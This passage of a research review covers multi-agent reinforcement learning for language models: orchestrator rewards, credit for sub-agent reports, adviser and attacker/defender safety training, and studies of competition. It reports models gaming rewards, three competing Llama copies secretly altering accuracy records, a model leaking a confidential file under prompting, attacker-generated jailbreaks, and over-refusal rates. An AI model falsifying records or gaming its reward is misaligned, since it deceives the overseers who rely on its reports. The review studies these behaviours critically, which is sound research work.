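The performance term scores the final result. The parallel term rewards creating sub-agents, and the finish term rewards the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

The parallel term prevents what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. Suppose that early in training the orchestrator succeeds on 50 percent of tasks alone but only 40 percent when it delegates, because it can't yet write clear instructions. If it were rewarded only for performance, it would learn to stop delegating before it got good at writing them. A bonus of 0.2 for creating sub-agents raises the average reward for delegating to 0.6, compared with 0.5 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps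 delegating and can improve.

However, an orchestrator could collect this bonus by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The finish term discourages this by rewarding completed subtasks, but an orchestrator could exploit that term too by handing out trivial subtasks.

Reducing both weights to zero removes the incentive for either trick and lets the orchestrator learn when to work alone. If it later succeeds on 90 percent of some kind of task alone and on 75 percent when it delegates, a permanent bonus of 0.2 for delegating would still give delegation the higher average reward, 0.95 against 0.90.

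Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps in an episode, which approximates how long the episode takes. A stage's critical steps are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 4, 6 and 20 steps, the stage has 21 critical steps, although the agents take 31 steps in total. Splitting the longest subtask between two sub-agents that take 10 steps each would reduce the critical steps to 11. If the orchestrator instead started a fourth sub-agent that repeated five steps of another's work, the stage would still have 21. The limit therefore encourages balanced subtasks but does little to discourage redundant ones.

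The training tasks also favour delegation, although they include no instruction to delegate. Many require searching a large number of independent sources or reading long documents, and a single agent would struggle to finish them within its limit.

### Moonshot's results and an outside test

Moonshot published the following comparison of Kimi K2.5 working alone and with sub-agents. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure facts on the web. WideSearch tests how well it gathers large collections of facts, and is scored by F1.

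| Test | One agent | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's internal test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The gain on BrowseComp comes largely from keeping the context short. A single agent accumulates search results until they no longer fit, whereas sub-agents keep most of this material out of the orchestrator's context. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history, its score rose to 74.9, which reduced the advantage of sub-agents from 17.8 points to 3.5. The largest remaining gain is on the internal test, which Moonshot designed to reward dividing up the work.

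Moonshot also reports that using sub-agents sped up work on WideSearch. The multi-agent system reached an F1 score of 30 percent three times as fast as a single agent, and a score of 70 percent 4.5 times as fast. These comparisons measure the whole system, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from training the orchestrator. Moonshot's training curves do show accuracy and parallel work rising together.

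An outside test gave less favourable results. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number. Kimi K2.5's average score was 32.8, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4 and about 40 for three other large open models. On tasks drawn from WideSearch, Kimi K2.5 scored 12.1, while those three scored between 29 and 36. But it was the best open model at diagnosing system failures and at a treasure hunt.

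Unlike in Moonshot's training, the orchestrators in this test couldn't use tools themselves, didn't see part of the task, and had to choose sub-agents from a set of other models. Kimi K2.5 may have learned to direct sub-agents like itself, which would resemble the overfitting to one partner that Yu and colleagues found. It may also use many sub-agents because the parallel bonus once rewarded this, and the limit on critical steps does little to correct it. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

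### Training both levels

If sub-agents learn too, training has to handle a varying number of them. An orchestrator may call two in one rollout and nine in another, and each call produces text to learn from. If the orchestrator and sub-agents share a policy, the sub-agents' text could dominate the update. Even with separate policies, the rollout with nine calls would influence the sub-agents more than the rollout with two. Zeng and colleagues' system had a related imbalance, where the parallel voters received three times as many updates as the aggregator.

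*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) presents M-GRPO, a version of GRPO for a main agent and the sub-agent it calls. M-GRPO computes advantages and an objective separately for each agent. The sub-agent's objective sums over all its calls, and a batching scheme evens out the number of calls across rollouts.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites WideSeek-R1, a 2026 system for broad web searches, as another that trains both the orchestrator and its sub-agents. The paper's own method, LEAD-RL, gives the clearest comparison between training the orchestrator alone and training both together. Several of the researchers work at Ant Group, a large Chinese technology company, and the team trained models with 35 billion and 124 billion parameters, far larger than those in most experiments on joint training.

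### Credit for each report

In LEAD-RL, the orchestrator and the sub-agents share a policy. The team is rewarded only for a correct final answer. LEAD-RL computes advantages with GRPO's formula, using four rollouts per question. The orchestrator receives its rollout's advantage unchanged, while a sub-agent's advantage also depends on the quality of its report.

A separate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, labels each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. It receives the question, the right answer, the sub-agent's instructions and the evidence the sub-agent found, but not the team's final answer. A report can be helpful without containing the answer, for example by ruling out a plausible wrong candidate. If the model's confidence in a helpful or harmful label is below 80 percent, the report counts as neutral. The table shows a sub-agent's advantage before any adjustment for the number of sub-agents.

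| Label | Team advantage of +1 | Team advantage of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The program then divides each sub-agent's advantage by the number of sub-agents in the rollout whose advantage is still nonzero. Suppose a successful team receives two helpful reports, one neutral and one harmful. The sub-agents that sent the helpful and neutral reports each get +1/3, and the one that sent the harmful report gets 0. If ten sub-agents all sent helpful reports, each would get +0.1, so the total is +1 in both cases. Another weight, which changes during training, sets how much the sub-agents count compared with the orchestrator.

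Wu and colleagues say that the labels only filter the team's credit and don't add a separate reward. In practice, the labels work much like a reward for good reports. Suppose half of all rollouts succeed and a report makes no difference to the outcome. Before the division, a helpful report receives +0.5 on average, a neutral one 0 and a harmful one −0.5. The labels therefore give sub-agents useful guidance even when the orchestrator ignores their work, but sub-agents could also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

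The next table compares the versions on BrowseComp. All three forms of reinforcement learning started from the same model, which Wu and colleagues had trained with supervised fine-tuning.

| Training after fine-tuning | Right answers | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Both levels, same advantage | 71.0% | 13.8% | 323 |
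| LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Training the orchestrator and sub-agents together with the same advantage improved accuracy by only 0.6 points over training the orchestrator alone, and both versions were less accurate than the model they started from. This joint training also made harmful reports more common and reduced helpful ones from 27 to 21 percent, which supports Moonshot's concern about ambiguous credit. LEAD-RL was 3.1 points more accurate than training the orchestrator alone, so joint training seems to need credit assigned to individual reports.

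The accuracy differences are still modest. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 points. LEAD-RL's 1-point gain over the fine-tuned model could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, since the original 124-billion-parameter model scored only 58.0 percent with sub-agents.

The reduction in critical steps is larger, at 39 percent compared with the fine-tuned model, although the reward does not include speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that fewer searches need repeating when reports are more reliable, but they did not measure this directly.

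The whole training process also taught the model to benefit from delegation. With sub-agents, the original model's score fell from 59.0 to 58.0 percent, while the trained model's rose from 66.5 to 73.5 percent. A model trained only to direct frozen sub-agents might lose some of this benefit after release. Wu and colleagues point out that if the updated weights run both roles, the orchestrator works with sub-agents it never trained with. Moonshot's tests used sub-agents based on Kimi K2.5, so its system may have this mismatch.

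### A team without an orchestrator

*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trains teams with no orchestrator. All the agents are copies of one model and can message each other whenever they choose. The team earns a reward if at least one agent finds the answer, minus up to a quarter for the tokens the whole team used. Every agent receives the same advantage. The program averages the update over all of a team's tokens before averaging over teams, so larger teams don't count more. Within a team, an agent that writes more still has more influence.

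The experiment has no orchestrator, so it can't show what joint training adds to training an orchestrator alone. It does show when a shared reward helps. In one task, each of four agents received a private number, and the team had to return all four in order. Teams of Qwen3-0.6B models succeeded 93 percent of the time with the shared reward but 13 percent when each agent was rewarded for its own answer. With individual rewards, sending a number helped only the other agents, so many agents waited to read the others' messages and never sent their own.

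The other task was to find the exit in a branching maze, which any agent could do by itself. Here individual rewards worked about as well as the shared one. Taking messages away from the teams with a shared reward still lowered success by 19 percentage points. Agents that could communicate divided up the branches and searched the same rooms less often.

Jha and colleagues also compared these teams with agents trained alone for the same number of rollouts, counting a group as successful if any member found the exit. The team's advantage was not significant with four agents after correction for multiple tests, but it was about 7 points with six. In groups of up to 16, the independent agents also found the exit almost every time, so communication mainly reduced the number of agents needed.

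The number task became harder as teams grew. If each number reaches a given agent 95 percent of the time, that agent gets all the numbers it needs 86 percent of the time in a team of four, but only 46 percent in a team of 16. The trained teams did better than the alternatives with 12 agents, three times as many as in training, but they struggled with 16. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might give different results.

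They also mention Avalon-M1, in which a built-in chief executive hires specialists and the agents learn from a collective reward. They say no one has shown that Avalon-M1 beats several independent attempts by one model trained at the same cost.

### What sub-agents add to finished coding tools

Developers of widely used coding tools have published less about training. Zhang's survey, which covers material up to 4 May 2026, found that OpenAI and Anthropic described how their products use sub-agents but not whether they trained the models to coordinate. By then, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had expanded to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps.

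In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested finished models, mainly in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The models had to build whole programs, either from a written specification (NL2Repo) or by reproducing a program they could run (ProgramBench). Each row of the table covers 30 randomly chosen tasks and gives the share of hidden tests passed and the average cost per task at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices.

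| Model and test | One agent | With sub-agents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Sub-agents gave small gains at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost, and a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent did at least as well for the same money. One task accounts for 2.5 of the 4.7 points GPT-6.1 Sol gained. Two runs with the same settings differed by about 7 points per task on average, so only the averages over many tasks are informative.

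Whether sub-agents saved time depended on how easily the work could be divided. On NL2Repo, whose tests check parts of a program separately, the average run took 19 minutes with sub-agents and 27 without. On ProgramBench, where the parts must work together before any test can pass, GPT-5.6 Sol took about 40 minutes either way. Moonshot's large time savings were on web searches, which agents can usually do independently.

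On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, sub-agents raised the average score by 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues think newer models need less help because they check their own work for longer. When the researchers told a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent to examine the original program thoroughly before writing code, its average score rose by 6.7 points, while the cost rose by only 50 percent. That is most of the 8.8-point gain from sub-agents, but the median gain was just 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for sub-agents, so a few tasks account for much of the average improvement.

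Lyu and colleagues also let agents work for many hours on three of the hard tasks. They found that a single agent often got stuck making small changes to the same code, and that it made faster early progress when restarted with an empty conversation. Starting from the same code, a series of these restarts did about as well as a new team of sub-agents at the same cost. As with Kimi K2.5 on BrowseComp, a single agent could get much of the benefit of using sub-agents by clearing its context.

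## What joint training does to refusal and honesty: WaltzRL and competing models

A jointly trained team can become safer even if one of its models does not. Suppose a responder gives unsafe answers to 40 percent of a set of harmful requests, and an adviser learns to catch and correct nine in ten of those answers. The team's rate of unsafe answers falls to 4 percent, but the responder used alone would still answer unsafely 40 percent of the time. If the responder had instead learned to refuse such requests itself, the team's rate could also be 4 percent, and the responder would still refuse them without the adviser. Only in this second case has the responder's disposition changed, meaning how it tends to behave across situations, including alone or with partners it did not train with.

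### How to test a disposition

Researchers can look for such a change by running the trained model alone, pairing it with an unfamiliar partner, or giving it a task unlike the one it trained on. The tests may give different results, as they did for MAPoRL's agents, which got better at mathematics in discussion but not alone.

Researchers need to compare each test result with the model's result before training and with the result of a model trained alone with the same reward. Without the second comparison, they can't tell whether a change came from the reward or from the partner. Refusal tests also have to include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

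### WaltzRL: a responder and a safety adviser

Models trained to refuse harmful requests often over-refuse, meaning they also refuse harmless requests that sound similar, such as "How can I steal someone's heart?" A common safeguard is a filter that replaces any answer it classifies as unsafe with a refusal, which can't reduce over-refusal and may increase it. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced WaltzRL, which trains an adviser model to help a responder model avoid both unsafe answers and over-refusal.

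The responder answers a request, and the adviser reads the request and the answer. The adviser reasons about the answer, labels it as unsafe, over-refusing or neither, and writes advice. If the adviser finds a problem, the responder sees the advice, but not the reasoning or the labels, and writes a new answer. Otherwise the first answer stands. The same rule applies in training and at deployment, with at most one round of advice.

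In one example, a user asks about legitimate ways to disguise the source of income, and the responder refuses. The adviser labels this an over-refusal and suggests describing blind trusts and offshore accounts in general terms, which the responder then does. Sometimes the adviser practically writes the answer. When the responder refuses to explain the advantages of downplaying environmental conservation, the adviser supplies a sample reply about differing views on conservation. The responder expands it into a balanced overview that mostly avoids the question. The overview still counts as a success because the over-refusal test only checks whether the model refused.

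### The adviser's reward

A classifier called WildGuard judges whether each answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The responder earns 1 for an answer that is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The adviser's reward is

reward = 0.65 × improvement × label + 0.25 × label + 0.1 × format

where the improvement is the responder's reward for the new answer minus its reward for the first one. The label term is 1 if the adviser's labels match WildGuard's verdict, and the format term is 1 if a program can read the adviser's output. If the adviser gives no advice, the improvement is 0.

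Both models start as Llama-3.1-8B and have separate policies. In the first stage, the responder stays frozen while the adviser learns the format and the labels. In the second stage, both learn, and the adviser no longer gets a separate 0.25 for correct labels, because most first answers are good by then and it could earn that bonus by approving everything. The table shows the adviser's reward in each case, assuming correct formatting. A good answer is one that earns the responder a reward of 1.

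| First answer | Adviser's labels | New answer | Reward, stage 1 | Reward, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Right | Good | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Bad | Right | Still bad | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Good | Right, so no advice | None | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Good or bad | Wrong | Any | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the second stage, the adviser gains nothing by approving a good answer and loses nothing by flagging one, so it should always flag when unsure. This incentive fits the results on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, where the adviser flagged 29.9 percent of answers after the first stage and 43.1 percent after the second.

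Many of these interventions were probably mistaken. The trained adviser mislabelled 39.4 percent of the first answers on OR-Bench. At most about a quarter of those errors were approved refusals, because an approved refusal becomes the final answer and the team refused only 9.9 percent of the requests. So unless the adviser also approved many unsafe answers to these harmless questions, it mislabelled at least two-thirds of the answers it flagged. The low final refusal rate suggests that these errors did little damage.

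Zhang and colleagues attribute much of their success to rewarding the adviser for how much the answer improves. When they rewarded it for the quality of the new answer instead, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.7 to 8.4 percent, while over-refusal fell slightly, from 7.6 to 6.7 percent. But an answer that the adviser rightly flags has a reward of 0, so the improvement equals the new answer's reward. The two versions can therefore differ only in other cases, for example if the second also rewards the adviser for staying silent after a good answer.

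### Safer answers and fewer refusals

The training set contained 10,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, written to get around safety training, and 10,000 harmless requests from OR-Bench. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers on three sets of harmful requests and the average percentage of refusals on two sets of harmless ones.

| System | Unsafe answers | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
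| Untrained responder | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Untrained responder with a filter | 9.0 | 29.8 |
| Responder trained alone | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| Responder trained alone, with a filter | 5.3 | 14.9 |
| Untrained responder and untrained adviser | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| Frozen responder and trained adviser | 5.1 | 14.2 |
| WaltzRL | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| WaltzRL, responder trained only on first answers | 3.7 | 8.6 |

Of the systems in the table, WaltzRL has the lowest rate of unsafe answers, and none refuses fewer harmless requests. These two results have different sources, since training only the adviser makes the team much safer, while most over-refusals disappear when only the responder is trained.

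Normally, the responder learns from a random mixture of its first answers and its revisions. In the version in the last row, it learns only from first answers, whose reward doesn't depend on the adviser. The responder gets no practice in using advice, yet the team is equally safe and refuses only 1 point more. Most of WaltzRL's benefit seems to come from pairing a well-trained responder with a well-trained adviser. The adviser still learned alongside the changing responder, so we can't tell whether two models trained entirely apart would do as well.

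Advice also has to be specific. Zhang and colleagues gave an untrained responder a standard sentence saying whether its answer was unsafe or over-refusing, based on WildGuard's own verdict. Unsafe answers fell to 7.0 percent, but over-refusals fell only to 16.6 percent, a higher rate than with advice from an untrained adviser. Apparently, a model that has refused a request as dangerous needs to be given a reason before it will comply.

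The gains depend partly on the test. Over-refusal fell from 45.3 to 9.9 percent on OR-Bench, which also supplied training requests. On FORTRESS, which wasn't used in training, it fell only from 6.0 to 5.4 percent, but there was little room for improvement. The rate of unsafe answers to FORTRESS's harmful requests fell from 40.4 to 6.2 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for the responder trained alone, so the adviser was especially useful against unfamiliar attacks. However, WildGuard provided both the training reward and the test scores, and the models may have learned to exploit its errors. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only fixed attacks, and that attackers who adapt to a defence tend to succeed more often.

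### Is the responder safer without its adviser?

Joint training probably improves the responder's own answers before it sees any advice, but the published results don't show by how much. The reward for these first answers rose during the second stage of training, so the responder got better at avoiding unsafe answers, needless refusals or both. The reward combines the two kinds of failure, and the tables of unsafe and refused answers describe the whole team. The responder trained alone may be the best guide, since it learned from the same reward. It gave unsafe answers 12.2 percent of the time, less than half the untrained model's rate but more than three times WaltzRL's.

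At the end of training, final answers still received clearly higher rewards than first answers. A developer who released the responder without its adviser would therefore lose part of the protection.

The experiment doesn't include an unfamiliar adviser either. Zhang and colleagues trained the adviser for one responder and suggest general-purpose advisers as future work. Testing the responder with other partners would also show whether it has become too deferential. In the published conversations, the advice appears where a user's message would go, and training rewards the responder for acting on it, so the responder might have become more willing to believe anyone who says a request is harmless. Measuring how often it accepts misleading assurances before and after training would show whether this happened.

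The responder's general ability hardly changed. The next table gives its scores without an adviser. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Responder | AlpacaEval | GPQA | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.2 | 34.8 | 68.0 | 37.0 |
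| After WaltzRL | 35.9 | 33.8 | 68.1 | 37.0 |

The TruthfulQA score, a rare before-and-after measurement related to honesty, did not change. But the test measures whether a model picks true statements over common misconceptions, not whether it would deceive someone to earn a reward.

On AlpacaEval's ordinary requests, the trained adviser stepped in 6.7 percent of the time and lowered the score by another 0.6 points. The untrained adviser stepped in 42.6 percent of the time and lowered the score by 5 points. Much of what the adviser learned was when to leave an answer alone, although its second-stage reward did not encourage this.

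### Opposed rewards: an attacker and a defender

Safety training can also use models with opposite goals. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which an attacker rewrites requests to mislead a defender, and the defender responds. A single shared policy plays both roles. The aim is a safer defender that works alone, so the normal test is to run the trained model without a partner.

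The defender earns a reward for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It earns another reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the reverse of both. It rewrites both kinds of request, and an additional reward encourages it to keep harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Refusing everything is therefore a poor strategy for the defender. If each reward is worth 1, it scores 2 on harmful requests but 0 on harmless ones, where answering safely would score 2.

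Liu and colleagues train one set of weights as both attacker and defender, with opposite rewards. They therefore normalize the advantages separately for each role, as Dr. MAS does, and report that this was critical. The finished defender has also been trained to write attacks, which they acknowledge could be misused against less secure models.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the defender responds safely to every request. If it answered some request unsafely, the attacker could send that request every time, and the defender would always get the lowest possible score. The defender could do better by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the attacker can produce any request, and it defines a safe response as one the judge accepts. It doesn't show that training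 reaches an equilibrium, and in practice the defenders still gave some unsafe answers.

The table shows results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-14B. HarmBench is another set of harmful requests, used here in its disguised form. Some versions also included supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier responses, to preserve how it handles ordinary conversation.

| Training | Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | Attacks that succeed, HarmBench | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | AlpacaEval |
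|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 51.4 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Defender and attacker | 27.2 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Defender only, with fine-tuning | 50.5 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Defender and attacker, with fine-tuning | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |
| Defender and attacker, without private reasoning | 30.8 | 3.1 | 94.8 | 37.7 |

Training the defender with an attacker made it more robust than training it alone. Some of the difference may come from general caution, since the jointly trained defender also refused harmless requests more often.

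The comparison may not isolate the value of an attacker that learns. According to the paper's description of the data, the defender trained alone saw only plain requests, while the other defender also saw disguised ones. A frozen attacker or a fixed set of disguised requests might have produced much of the same gain.

The large drop in AlpacaEval scores doesn't seem to come from the game. In most versions, the model reasons privately before each reply, and without fine-tuning these versions scored about 21 to 23. The version without private reasoning scored 37.7 and was similarly safe. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, leaving out private reasoning caused severe over-refusal, with the defender answering only 52.8 percent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 93.6 percent for the full method.

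Liu and colleagues also tested their defenders against three automated attackers that were not used in training. For Qwen2.5-14B, the success rates of the two attackers that send single messages fell from 21.8 to 10.8 percent and from 17.0 to 10.5 percent. The third, which holds longer conversations, still succeeded 66 percent of the time, down from 76. The training game lasts only one exchange, so the defender had no practice resisting attacks that develop gradually. This test did not include the defender trained alone, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from joint training.

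The benefits also varied with the starting model. After full training, Llama-3.1-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 24.7 to 21.4. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of Llama that had almost no ability to refuse. Its rate of harmful answers to HarmBench's plain requests fell from 74.7 to 4.8 percent, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it answered also fell, from 99.2 to 80.6 percent. The game can evidently teach a model to refuse, but the resulting model refuses less selectively than the more careful models the game usually starts from.

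Other methods can cause far more over-refusal. Liu and colleagues tested latent adversarial training for comparison, and it almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama. But it also reduced the share of harmless questions Llama answered in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, from 92.4 percent to 0.4 percent.

WaltzRL and Self-RedTeam both report results for Llama-3.1-8B on WildJailbreak, but the results don't show which approach is better. The untrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time in one experiment and 67.5 percent in the other, so the conditions must have differed. WaltzRL's score is also for a team of models rather than a single model, as in Self-RedTeam.

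### Three models told to compete

Training models to compete could affect honesty as well as refusal. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' study sometimes invented quotations to win debates, but that doesn't show that the same model would be less honest outside debates.

*The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) seems to provide more direct evidence from three competing models. The researchers trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B in parallel to write programs. They told each copy that only the most accurate of the three would survive, gave the copies' current accuracies as 75, 80 and 70 percent, and named the files that recorded them. Although the training reward depended only on solving ordinary programming problems, all three models wrote programs that secretly changed the records, raising their own figures or lowering a rival's.

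The leading model did this least often, which fits the idea that it had less reason to cheat. But the messages differed in tone as well as in the figures. The leader's message told it to defend its position, while the last-place model's message described an "urgent crisis".

The experiment shows how models behave when their prompt describes them as competitors, but it doesn't show that joint training made them dishonest. The models learned side by side, but their rewards and updates didn't depend on each other's work, and the experiment had no version without rivals for comparison. In the same paper, a single Llama model behaved harmfully in 74.4 percent of training runs when its prompt supplied only background information that made such behaviour tempting, so harmful behaviour evidently didn't require rivals.

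Zhang and colleagues' counting method may also make the behaviour look more common than it is. They count a run as risky if even one output does something harmful, and they stop the run at that point or after 20 training steps. If each step produces 32 outputs, a model that tampers with the records in 0.5 percent of its outputs would be counted as risky in 96 percent of runs.

A longer test with one model suggests that training can reduce the behaviour. The prompt told the model to leak a confidential file, and Zhang and colleagues tracked how often it complied over 60 training steps. When the reward depended only on solving the programming problem, harmful outputs quickly became rare but didn't disappear. The model tended to write harmful code instead of a solution, so these outputs received little reward. When a second reward favoured following the system prompt, harmful outputs became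 more frequent. The judge for this reward gave its highest scores to programs that carried out the harmful instruction, so the increase is unsurprising.

To test for a lasting effect, researchers would need to remove the message about the contest after training. If the models still falsified records more often than models trained without rivals, the contest would have changed their disposition.

### Training for an audience's approval

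El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition that does change the weights. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were instructed to stay truthful while writing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different biographies, who chose between the two messages. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to write more like the winning message. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

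Each model therefore competed only with its own alternative draft, and no rival trained alongside it. The results are evidence about how rewarding approval affects a model trained alone, which is the baseline any claim about joint training would need.

GPT-4o checked the messages for misleading or harmful content before and after training. The table gives the percentage it flagged for the version with text feedback.

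| Content | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Most of the rates rose but usually remained low. The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing that El and Zou report in their abstract is Llama's increase from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more pitches among the 1,024 in the test. The most striking figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 percent on social media, while Llama's rate on the same task fell. Populist rhetoric, the most common of the five behaviors, is not necessarily dishonest.

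The abstract also wrongly pairs results from different setups. It reports the 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but the sales gain comes from the version without text feedback, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. El and Zou repeated GPT-4o's checks three times, but the reported variation doesn't include differences between training runs. They also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human judgments on 20 messages for each kind of content. The two mostly agreed, but 20 messages are too few to estimate how many false alarms occur when only one or two messages in a hundred are flagged.

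They then repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education level instead of biographies. The trained models won approval at least as well as before. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18.0 percent and populist rhetoric by 19.3 percent, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7 percent. Learning to please an audience therefore doesn't always make a model less honest, and what the model learns to say depends on the audience.

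People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But El and Zou tested the models only on new examples of the tasks used in training. A model that exaggerates in a sales pitch may still answer a factual question honestly, so these results don't show that training made the model less honest in general.
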